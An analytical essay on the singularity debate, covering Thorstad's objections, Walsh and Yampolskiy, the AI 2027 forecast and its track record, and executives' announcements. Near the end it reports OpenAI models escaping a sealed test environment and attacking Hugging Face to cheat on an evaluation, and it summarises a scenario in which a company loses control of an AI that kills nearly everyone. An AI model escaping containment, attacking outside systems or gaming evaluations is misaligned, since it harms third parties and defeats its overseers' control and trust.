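*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the most careful philosophical case against Chalmers and Bostrom. Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is meaningful and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes only the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. He notes that in one version of Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

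Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need unusually strong evidence. His second is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not the people working on them.

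His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's running time were cut, the program would run only ten times faster. Building factories, mining materials and generating power are slow steps that smarter software can't eliminate. His fourth reason is that growth eventually meets physical limits. The smallest transistors, he writes, are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more closely makes chips harder to cool.

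These two points show that an explosion would have limits, but not that it would be small. Thorstad goes too far when he concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt one. In his own example, the program still becomes ten times faster, and research ten times faster than today's would be a very large change.

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. He relies on the 2022 study that found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. He also points out that a leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware has to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and explain what that means.

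Thorstad then challenges the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had defended it by observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in results, since Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing much. Thorstad objects first that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success doesn't show what would happen in the fiftieth round of improvement. His second objection is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections are sound, and they leave the thesis with almost no direct support.

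Thorstad finds three faults in Bostrom's case. Some of Bostrom's scenarios, such as buying more hardware, are plausible but would not sustain growth for long. Others, such as a single insight that produces superintelligence, just restate the hope that superintelligence will arrive. Bostrom also wrongly assumes that roughly constant effort kept computing power doubling every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, was falling. By 2014, chipmakers needed eighteen times as much research as in 1971 to keep up the same pace.

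This last objection is weaker than it looks, because the eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for each *doubling*, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each added *unit*. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip grew a few million times, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistors, Bostrom would be broadly right about recalcitrance. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his fifth reason, that intelligence rose far more slowly than transistor counts.

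### What a straight line means

Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, as the odds of winning at chess show. Chalmers had noticed that the same problem affects his own argument. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the same machines go up by equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and the proportionality thesis fails. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) makes the same point against people who predict an exponential rise in intelligence.

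Hutter gives a more extreme example, in which a chess program's skill rises steadily from 0 towards 1, where 1 is perfect play. There is no explosion on this scale, but if a researcher records 1 ÷ (1 − skill) instead, the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter thinks the original scale describes the program better.

So neither side can settle the question by pointing to the shape of a curve. Thorstad is right that his opponents have to say which scale they mean and why it matters. But linear gains were enough for chess programs to surpass the world champion. His results also measure the gains from computing power more than the gains from ideas. In two of the five fields, researchers have since made sudden advances with new methods. DeepMind's AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and by 2023 AI weather models could beat the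 best conventional forecasts on most measures while using far less computing power per forecast.

Thorstad also invited defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had improved exponentially, and said none had done so. In 2025 the research group METR began publishing a candidate, the length of task that an AI can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially. This partly meets his challenge, but companies were also increasing their spending on AI exponentially, so the trend doesn't show that AI was driving its own improvement.

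The strongest reply to the argument from diminishing returns is a reader's comment on *Summary*, a post condensing Thorstad's paper. Ideas can get harder to find while the amount of research grows even faster, so progress can speed up even as each step gets harder. Chipmaking shows that the difficulty can be mild. Research increased eighteenfold over 43 years, or only about 7 percent a year, and this kept transistor counts growing by about 41 percent a year. The comment also focuses on how much research all the machines do together rather than how intelligent one machine is. A million AI researchers of ordinary ability could change the world even if none of them were a superintelligence in Chalmers's sense.

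Another reader asked why the growth had to be "sustained" when a few days of it might be enough. The reply was that a short burst could resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. But whether growth amounts to a break in history depends on how many doublings take place and where they begin, and a fast enough burst could fit many doublings into a few days.

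### Who has to prove what

Thorstad believes the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion, and that people should give it a low probability until they produce strong evidence. Chalmers had divided the burden, asking sceptics to say which premise fails and believers to show that none does. Thorstad has done what Chalmers asked of sceptics, and much better than most of the original commentators did.

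Thorstad is less consistent about how much he has proved. He writes in his paper that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but he concludes only that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis. His evidence supports only the weaker claim. He had already softened his language about the growth assumptions, which he called "scientifically implausible" in a working paper with the same title (Thorstad 2022) and "undersupported" in the published version.

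Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like this one are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. This describes much of the debate well, since Thorstad thinks of drug discovery and crop yields, while the readers who answered him think of the long acceleration of the world economy. But the proportionality thesis is also a claim about particular machines, and researchers could test it by measuring whether better AI systems produce proportionately better successors.

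### Walsh's six arguments and Yampolskiy's answers

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that this would lead to runaway growth in their intelligence. Roman Yampolskiy replied point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), although he had published nearly the same objections himself.

| Walsh's argument | Yampolskiy's answer |
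|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog: speed is not intelligence, and a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. | Nobody has tried. With thousands of years of training, a dog might learn. |
| Anthropocentric: nothing makes the human level a special tipping point. | People can in principle carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory, so the human level may be special. |
| Meta-intelligence: being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. | A superintelligence would be better than people at everything, including AI research. |
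| Diminishing returns: if each gain is half the one before, intelligence never more than doubles. | Shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. |
| Limits of intelligence: physics, and perhaps complexity itself, restricts any mind. | The limits may be so far away that they make no practical difference. |
| Computational complexity: no amount of speed makes unsolvable problems solvable. | A superintelligence doesn't need to solve them. |

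Yampolskiy's last two answers are convincing. A limit matters only if it is close, and people also manage without solving unsolvable problems. His answer on diminishing returns is mathematically correct but does little to support predictions of a rapid takeoff. If the first improvement adds one unit, the second half a unit, the third a third of a unit, and so on, it takes 12,367 improvements to add ten units.

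He thought meta-intelligence was probably the strongest objection, but his answer to it is circular. A superintelligence would be good at AI research by definition, but the loop is supposed to explain how a less capable system becomes a superintelligence.

Hutter's account of the relation between speed and intelligence is more careful than the argument about dogs. He imagines a society of minds living inside a computer. If the minds and their simulated surroundings both run twice as fast, the minds notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what they can learn from the same information. If the extra computing power is used to add more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society may invent things faster. People outside might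 therefore see an explosion of activity even though no single mind had become a superintelligence.

Thinking faster also helps less when the thinker has to wait for experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates searchers that test one hypothesis at a time. More intelligent searchers choose better hypotheses, but their tests take just as long. Even a searcher that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and only 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as with software.

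Luuk also derives a limit on how much intelligence helps. A perfect searcher can be at most ten times as fast as one that deliberately picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. This limit depends on his assumption that an intelligent searcher can't invent a cheaper test or learn more from a single result. The point about waiting is more general. It applies strongly to drugs and factories but less to AI research, where many experiments are computer programs, although large ones can still occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

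### The arguments after the AI results of 2025 and 2026

Walsh's original point about meta-intelligence is weaker now than when he made it. In 2016 he could write that deep learning had not improved itself, and that people had worked out every improvement to its algorithms. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses its Gemini models to write and test programs, had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini and cut the training time by 1 percent. This was AI improving AI, though a 1 percent saving is weak feedback of the kind in the Google search example. AI companies have since handed much more of their programming and research to their models, so the open question is how strong the feedback has become.

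The comparison with a fast-thinking dog is only partly right. The reasoning models that became standard in 2025 solve harder problems when they have more time to work on them, so extra thinking does improve ability once a system is good enough to use it. But each equal gain in test scores typically requires multiplying the computing time, as Thorstad described. Models had still overtaken most experts in large parts of mathematics and programming by late 2026. Apparently they can reach superhuman performance despite poor returns on computing power when companies are willing to multiply their spending.

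Chalmers's second premise has held up well, because machine learning turned out to be an extendible method. Developers kept getting better models by training larger networks for longer and improving the training. However, his correlation obstacles look more serious than they did in 2010. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and getting better at writing proofs and programs has not made it equally good at everything else.

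Developments since 2008 partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. As Hanson expected, progress has taken years of heavy investment, and several companies have kept pace with one another by copying and building on each other's ideas. But he also expected AI to need many separately built tools and bodies of knowledge, whereas one general method now produces systems that write essays, prove theorems and program computers, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky's central prediction concerns what happens after AI takes over its own improvement, so progress directed by people can't refute it.

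The proportionality thesis also remains unsettled. People still chose the goals and directed much of the research behind the models of 2026, so there is not yet a series of AI generations in which each one mostly designed the next. Thorstad's objection that the thesis lacks evidence over many rounds of improvement therefore still holds, as does Chalmers's point that nobody has shown it to be false.

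## The AI 2027 scenario and its record so far

Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each step after it. In April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which all of those steps happen by the end of 2027. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models take over its research and build their own successors. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI before he started the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that drafted the scenario. Scott Alexander, whose 2019 essay linked population growth to the singularity, rewrote the draft to make it readable. The group ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Many of the scenario's predictions are specific enough to check, and the 2025 and 2026 period it covers is nearly over.

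### The story

The scenario gives a research speed-up for each stage, which is how many times as fast OpenBrain finds better algorithms as its staff would without AI. At a speed-up of 3, OpenBrain makes three weeks' worth of progress in one week. The figure accounts for time spent waiting for experiments.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
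| Early 2026 | Writes code well under close supervision | 1.5 |
| End of 2026 | The same model, improved | 2 |
| January 2027 | Runs experiments almost as well as top experts, but is worse than most of the staff at choosing them | 3 |
| March 2027 | Does any programming task as well as the best engineer, faster and more cheaply ("superhuman coder") | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, with people adding a little judgement | 10 |
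| August 2027 | Does all AI research tasks as well as the best person ("superhuman AI researcher") | 25 |
| September 2027 | Each copy is better at AI research than any person | 50 |
| November 2027 | Is vastly better than any person at AI research | not given |
| December 2027 | Is much better than the best person at every intellectual task | not given |

The story then has two endings. If OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, it loses control of its AI, which eventually kills nearly everyone. If it slows down to fix the problem, people stay in charge. The dates for November and December belong to the first ending.

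*AI 2027* does allow for bottlenecks and diminishing returns. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times faster, partly because experiments have to wait for chips. Better algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from more compute, which keeps growing at its old pace, so in June a tenfold research speed-up makes overall progress only about five times faster. If research went a hundred times faster, the cost of training a given model would halve every few days, but it could perhaps halve only five to ten times before reaching a limit.

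### Where the dates came from

The forecasters worked out the date of the superhuman coder first. They started from METR's measurements of AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. If the doublings kept getting faster, AI systems in March 2027 would succeed 80 percent of the time at programming tasks that take a person years. They then added time to account for the differences between METR's tidy test tasks and real work.

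AI 2027 estimates how long people would need to reach each later milestone without AI, then divides by the expected speed-up. Multiplying the time between milestones by the speed-ups in the table roughly recovers those estimates. Between March and August 2027 the speed-up rises from 4 to 25, so those five months contain a little over four years of research at the human pace. The three months from August to November contain at least eleven years. Nobody can look these numbers up, because they describe how long people would take to make discoveries that no one has made yet.

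The title misled many readers about how confident the group was. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for the milestones, but each thought they would probably come later. Both can be true because the other possible dates stretch over decades. Eli Lifland, one of the five, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median (the date he thought the milestones were equally likely to come before or after) when they began writing. By publication, his median had moved later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about an 80% chance that progress would be slower. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the estimates, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the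 others did.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized the roughly 300-line program behind the first date. The main complaint in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) was that the forecasters had given a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Such a curve is hyperbolic and reaches infinity on a date that depends very little on how good AI is today.

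A calculation with round numbers shows why. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person 15 minutes, the next doubling takes four months, and a superhuman coder must handle tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That requires 13 doublings. If each takes four months, the superhuman coder arrives in 52 months. If each is 10 percent shorter than the last, it arrives in 30 months, and the curve becomes infinite after 40. Now suppose AI can do only 15-second tasks, one-sixtieth as long. This delays the superhuman coder by two years if the doubling time is constant, but by less than five months if it shrinks. With a shrinking doubling time, evidence about present ability therefore hardly affects the forecast, which depends almost entirely on the assumed length of the first doubling and the assumed 10 percent.

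It was reasonable to expect some acceleration, because an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. But this doesn't determine when the curve starts to bend or how sharply. titotal also pointed out that the supposedly exponential version of the model wasn't exponential, because it assumed that AI was already speeding up research. Another of titotal's criticisms was that a widely shared graph of the forecast hadn't come from the model. The forecasters later conceded the point about the graph. In a note added to *AI 2027* in December 2025, they said they had drawn the original curve incorrectly and replaced it with one the model had produced.

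Lifland had read titotal's article before publication and had already released a corrected model that met some of the objections. The group argued that this was still the least bad model anyone had, and that publishing it let others see where the dates came from. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who had tried the code reported setting the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but still defended the use of flawed models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

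That defence isn't good enough, because the model did more than illustrate a guess. A simulation that gives a probability for each year looks like independent evidence for the guess, but this one's results mostly reflected its makers' assumptions. Lifland seems to have partly suspected this. His model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he had published 2030 as his own median because he didn't trust the model.

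### Later dates, then earlier ones

The corrections of summer 2025 made the model's median forecast about a year and a half later. In December the AI Futures Project replaced that model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. News articles treated this as a retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that their own estimates had shifted gradually, and much less than the model's.

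The forecast dates soon began to move earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is AI so capable that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to program. By April his median was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In August the forecasters stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. titotal had made similar points. Their preferred method now started from how much AI sped up programmers at AI companies. They subtracted 1 from this speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumed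 that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

This method is easier to check than the old one, but its result is still sensitive to uncertain estimates. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date moves to the spring of 2029. If the doubling time was 3.5 months, the date moves to November 2027. The group worked out that doubling time from surveys that asked Anthropic's staff how much faster they felt they were working.

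The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

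All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. They count an AI researcher as superhuman if a company would prefer a research department made up only of such systems to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave even odds of such an AI before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028.

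The forecasters reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending what staff reported about their productivity gave mid-2028. When they ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on data from the same few months at the same company. Keeping only the matching runs also fits the forecast to one uncertain estimate, which had a range of 1.3 to 3 and which the model had given a 4 percent chance. The model may be wrong, but some of the mismatch may be measurement error.

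Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought the people making large revisions should have made them months earlier, and worried that some were now overreacting.

### Late 2026 in the scenario and in fact

The forecasters have graded their own predictions twice. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the predicted quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The August update raised this figure to 70–90 percent. Todd (2026), who is outside the group, made some of the same comparisons in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

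| | In the scenario | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Overall AI progress at the leading company, compared with no help from AI | About 1.5 times as fast, rising to 2 in January | About 1.7 times as fast in November |
| Lag of the best Chinese models | About six months | About four months on one index, which may understate it |
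| Chinese government | Starts merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| Security at the leading company | Good enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Not yet at that level, in the forecasters' view |

The second row, AI's contribution to research, matters most for the singularity. In August it was much further behind the scenario than most of the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of it for early 2025. In November they judged it to be five months ahead. The table's figures for the scenario come from a simpler conversion, which counts algorithms as half of all progress and gives a lead of only a month or two. Either way, the estimate went from well behind to ahead in one quarter, probably as much because the contribution is hard to measure as because AI changed.

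AI 2027 was clearly wrong about China and security. The group counts public attention to AI as its largest numerical error, though it suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this. The scenario correctly predicted the main commercial development of 2026, that companies would concentrate on AI that writes code and use it to speed up their own research. But it gives one company a lead of three to nine months over its American rivals, whereas in late 2026 the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close in ability. It also did not predict that AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

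*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a harsher comparison, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80 percent reliability, the scenario's curve implied that AI would complete tasks more than a hundred times as long as those it completed inside the two companies. Some of this gap exists because the curve extends results from well-specified tests, and everyday research is messier. The forecasters knew about that difference and tried to allow for it. Still, a hundredfold gap is several years of doublings at the old pace. If METR is also right about Anthropic, then AI can speed up research considerably by doing many short jobs for people who supervise it, and time horizons were always a poor guide to the speed-up.

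### Whose forecasts have held up

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier year-by-year story, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, that developers would get better answers by letting them think for longer, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that single training runs would cost $100 million. It also got a good deal wrong, including how effective AI propaganda would be. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story as far as AGI, but says in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* announcement that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

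People with excellent records in other fields did much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long forecasting tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent. The AI specialists put it higher, but still below 10 percent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

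Forecasters have kept underestimating AI, which is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single event with a 2.3 percent chance. Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts with results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among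 the most accurate forecasts.

This record deserves respect, but it is only limited evidence that the forecasters' reasoning was sound. When AI advances faster than most people expect, the boldest forecasts score well whatever the reasons behind them, and these forecasters' dates rested partly on a model with serious faults. They did well in 2025 and 2026 mostly because they expected existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores to continue, while more cautious people expected them to fade.

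### From capabilities to takeoff

*AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. For the first two years, the forecasters extrapolated trends in a straight line. From 2027, AI's effect on its own development starts to push progress above those trends, and the forecasters thought events could easily go five times faster or slower than in the story. At the slower pace, getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take almost four years instead of nine months.

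A good record on the first part is therefore only indirect evidence for the second. The 1960 population formula fitted estimates covering nearly two thousand years, then failed when people began to respond differently to prosperity. Full automation could change how AI research progresses just as much. Once people no longer contribute, progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, how much an AI researcher can learn from a limited supply of chips, and whether skill at AI research carries over to everything else. The forecasters estimated all of these, but no events in 2025 or 2026 fully tested their estimates.

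Tadepalli (2026) develops the last point in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research. But they doubt that an AI that excels at this research could quickly build one that excels at medicine or management, because that would require data from outside the laboratory, which takes time to collect. METR's report covered only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that extra compute for experiments explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR allowed.

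The evidence does have some bearing on takeoff, though. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings strongly support the view that full automation will come sooner, and moderately support the view that an intelligence explosion will follow it. Some economists had argued that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop extra research labour from achieving much. If AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, the strongest versions of that argument are wrong. Davidson adds that the shortage could still limit progress later, which he always thought more plausible, and that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

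Kokotajlo and his colleagues deserve to be taken seriously on when AI will automate AI research, more so than the superforecasters who bet against them. Their claim that superintelligence will follow a superhuman coder by nine months has much less support. The first direct check comes in early 2027, because the scenario has the research speed-up rising from a factor of 2 at the end of December 2026 to a factor of 4 in March 2027. If the speed-up stayed near 2 while the models kept improving, that would suggest that bottlenecks were already offsetting the gains. If it reached 4, the feedback loop would be getting stronger on schedule, but people would still be choosing most of the experiments.

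## Executives' announcements and the charge of hype

*AI 2027* came with a published model, and its forecasters have graded their own predictions. Heads of AI companies have announced the singularity with much less explanation, usually in a blog post, a podcast or a message on X. Critics dismiss these announcements as hype, and many also describe the pursuit of AGI as a sales pitch, a religion or a grab for power.

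### What the company heads said

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his fullest statement in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. His evidence was that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, and that scientists said AI had made them two or three times as productive. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described two other loops, in which AI's earnings pay for more data centres and robots may soon build more robots.

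Only the claim about scientists' productivity bears on the speed of research, and Altman named no study, field or method of measurement to support it. He also expected surprisingly little disruption. People in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and progress would follow "one smooth curve" that always looks steep ahead and flat behind. This is Kurzweil's exponential curve, which has no point of no return. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, calls the essay self-contradictory and criticizes Altman for never defining "singularity".

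Altman's gentle version of the singularity is also hard to test. If wonders soon come to seem routine, as he says, noticing nothing unusual is not evidence against him. But one of his predictions was definite enough to check. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and it did, most clearly in mathematics.

On 25 July 2026 Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Journalists explained the word in different ways, either as AI that surpasses humans (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*) or as AI that can improve itself (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*).

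Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not prove Altman right. The models were pursuing a task people had set, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was still able to shut them down. The break-in is good evidence of hacking skill and poor security, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI research is accelerating.

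Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object that today's models cannot make themselves smarter. A model's internal numbers stay fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face did not change as a result. They are right about this, but Good's argument only requires a machine to design a better successor, and a fixed model can help with that by writing code and running experiments. Their better point is that people still start and direct the process. They also say the singularity has a precise meaning, but Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term.

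Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, had been making the same announcement since January. LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January that he had told the *Moonshots* podcast "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described as the point at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. His evidence was that algorithms, chips and data were all improving. But *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026* (Umeh, 2026) reports that two weeks later, at Davos, he still only predicted that AI could surpass human intelligence that year. On 31 January he saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages. Fortune (2026) describes the agents swapping technical tips and complaining about their owners, which is not a sign of self-improvement. In late July Musk repeated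 that "We are in the Singularity", this time because AI was "already superhuman at many things".

Musk's record gives little reason to trust his dates. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when it didn't arrive he moved the date to 2026, as Electrek (2026) points out.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has been more careful. In an October 2024 essay he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but gave no argument for the date. He also rejected the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within days, because experiments, hardware and human institutions take time. Anthropic has since published figures on its own research. It describes full recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable" but says it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. On 12 September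 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) report in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed.

If hype means claiming more than the evidence supports, Musk's announcements clearly qualify. Altman's July remark does too if he meant that machines had surpassed people in general. If he meant that AI was speeding up its own development, he was probably right, but that is much milder than what Vinge called the singularity.

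### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Whether a system meets this definition depends on whether physical work counts and whether one adds up tasks, hours or wages. The economic value of work can also change once AI does it. If AI took over all bookkeeping, the price of bookkeeping would probably collapse. Bookkeeping would then make up a tiny share of what people pay for, so automating it would count for little under the definition.

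OpenAI later agreed to a very different test. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology that did not extend to AGI, so the two companies needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites a leaked agreement that set the threshold at a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. This makes some sense in a contract, because accountants can check a profit, but it is useless as a definition of intelligence. Apple makes about $100 billion a year, mostly by selling phones, while fierce competition could keep the profits from a real AGI far below that. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI by OpenAI.

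Other leaders have avoided defining AGI. Hanna and Bender quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI was talking a lot about recursive self-improvement and wrote, "I think it's their new AGI." Recursive self-improvement is just as loosely defined, since Ord and Anthropic use the term for very different things.

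The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that this vagueness makes claims about AGI hard to contest. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible. Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming a specific test, as the AI Futures Project did for its automated coder.

### The commercial motive

The most common criticism is that executives announce the singularity because it brings in money. Musk's January podcast came out as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek connects his claims to falling sales and profits at Tesla. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches", and Marcus thinks outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. The AI Now Institute adds that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for the chips and data centres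 that companies need.

A motive like this makes an announcement weak evidence, because the executive might well have made it even if the singularity hadn't begun. Suppose an executive has an 80 percent chance of announcing the singularity if it has begun and a 60 percent chance if it hasn't. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that it had begun should then raise that estimate to only about 13 percent. Many critics want to lower the estimate below 10 percent, but the announcement gives no reason to do that, so they need evidence about AI.

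Some critics say that warnings about AI are hype too. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of extinction makes flawed products look all-powerful and so helps to sell them. This may sometimes be true. But if optimism, warnings and calls for a slowdown all count as marketing, nothing a company said could be evidence against the charge of hype. Samrat X and Sharma sensibly point out that AI bosses may be trying to fool the public about a danger that is nevertheless real.

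Some of the people giving warnings also have less commercial interest in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. In September 2026 he said a 10 percent chance of human extinction was not unreasonable, but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it.

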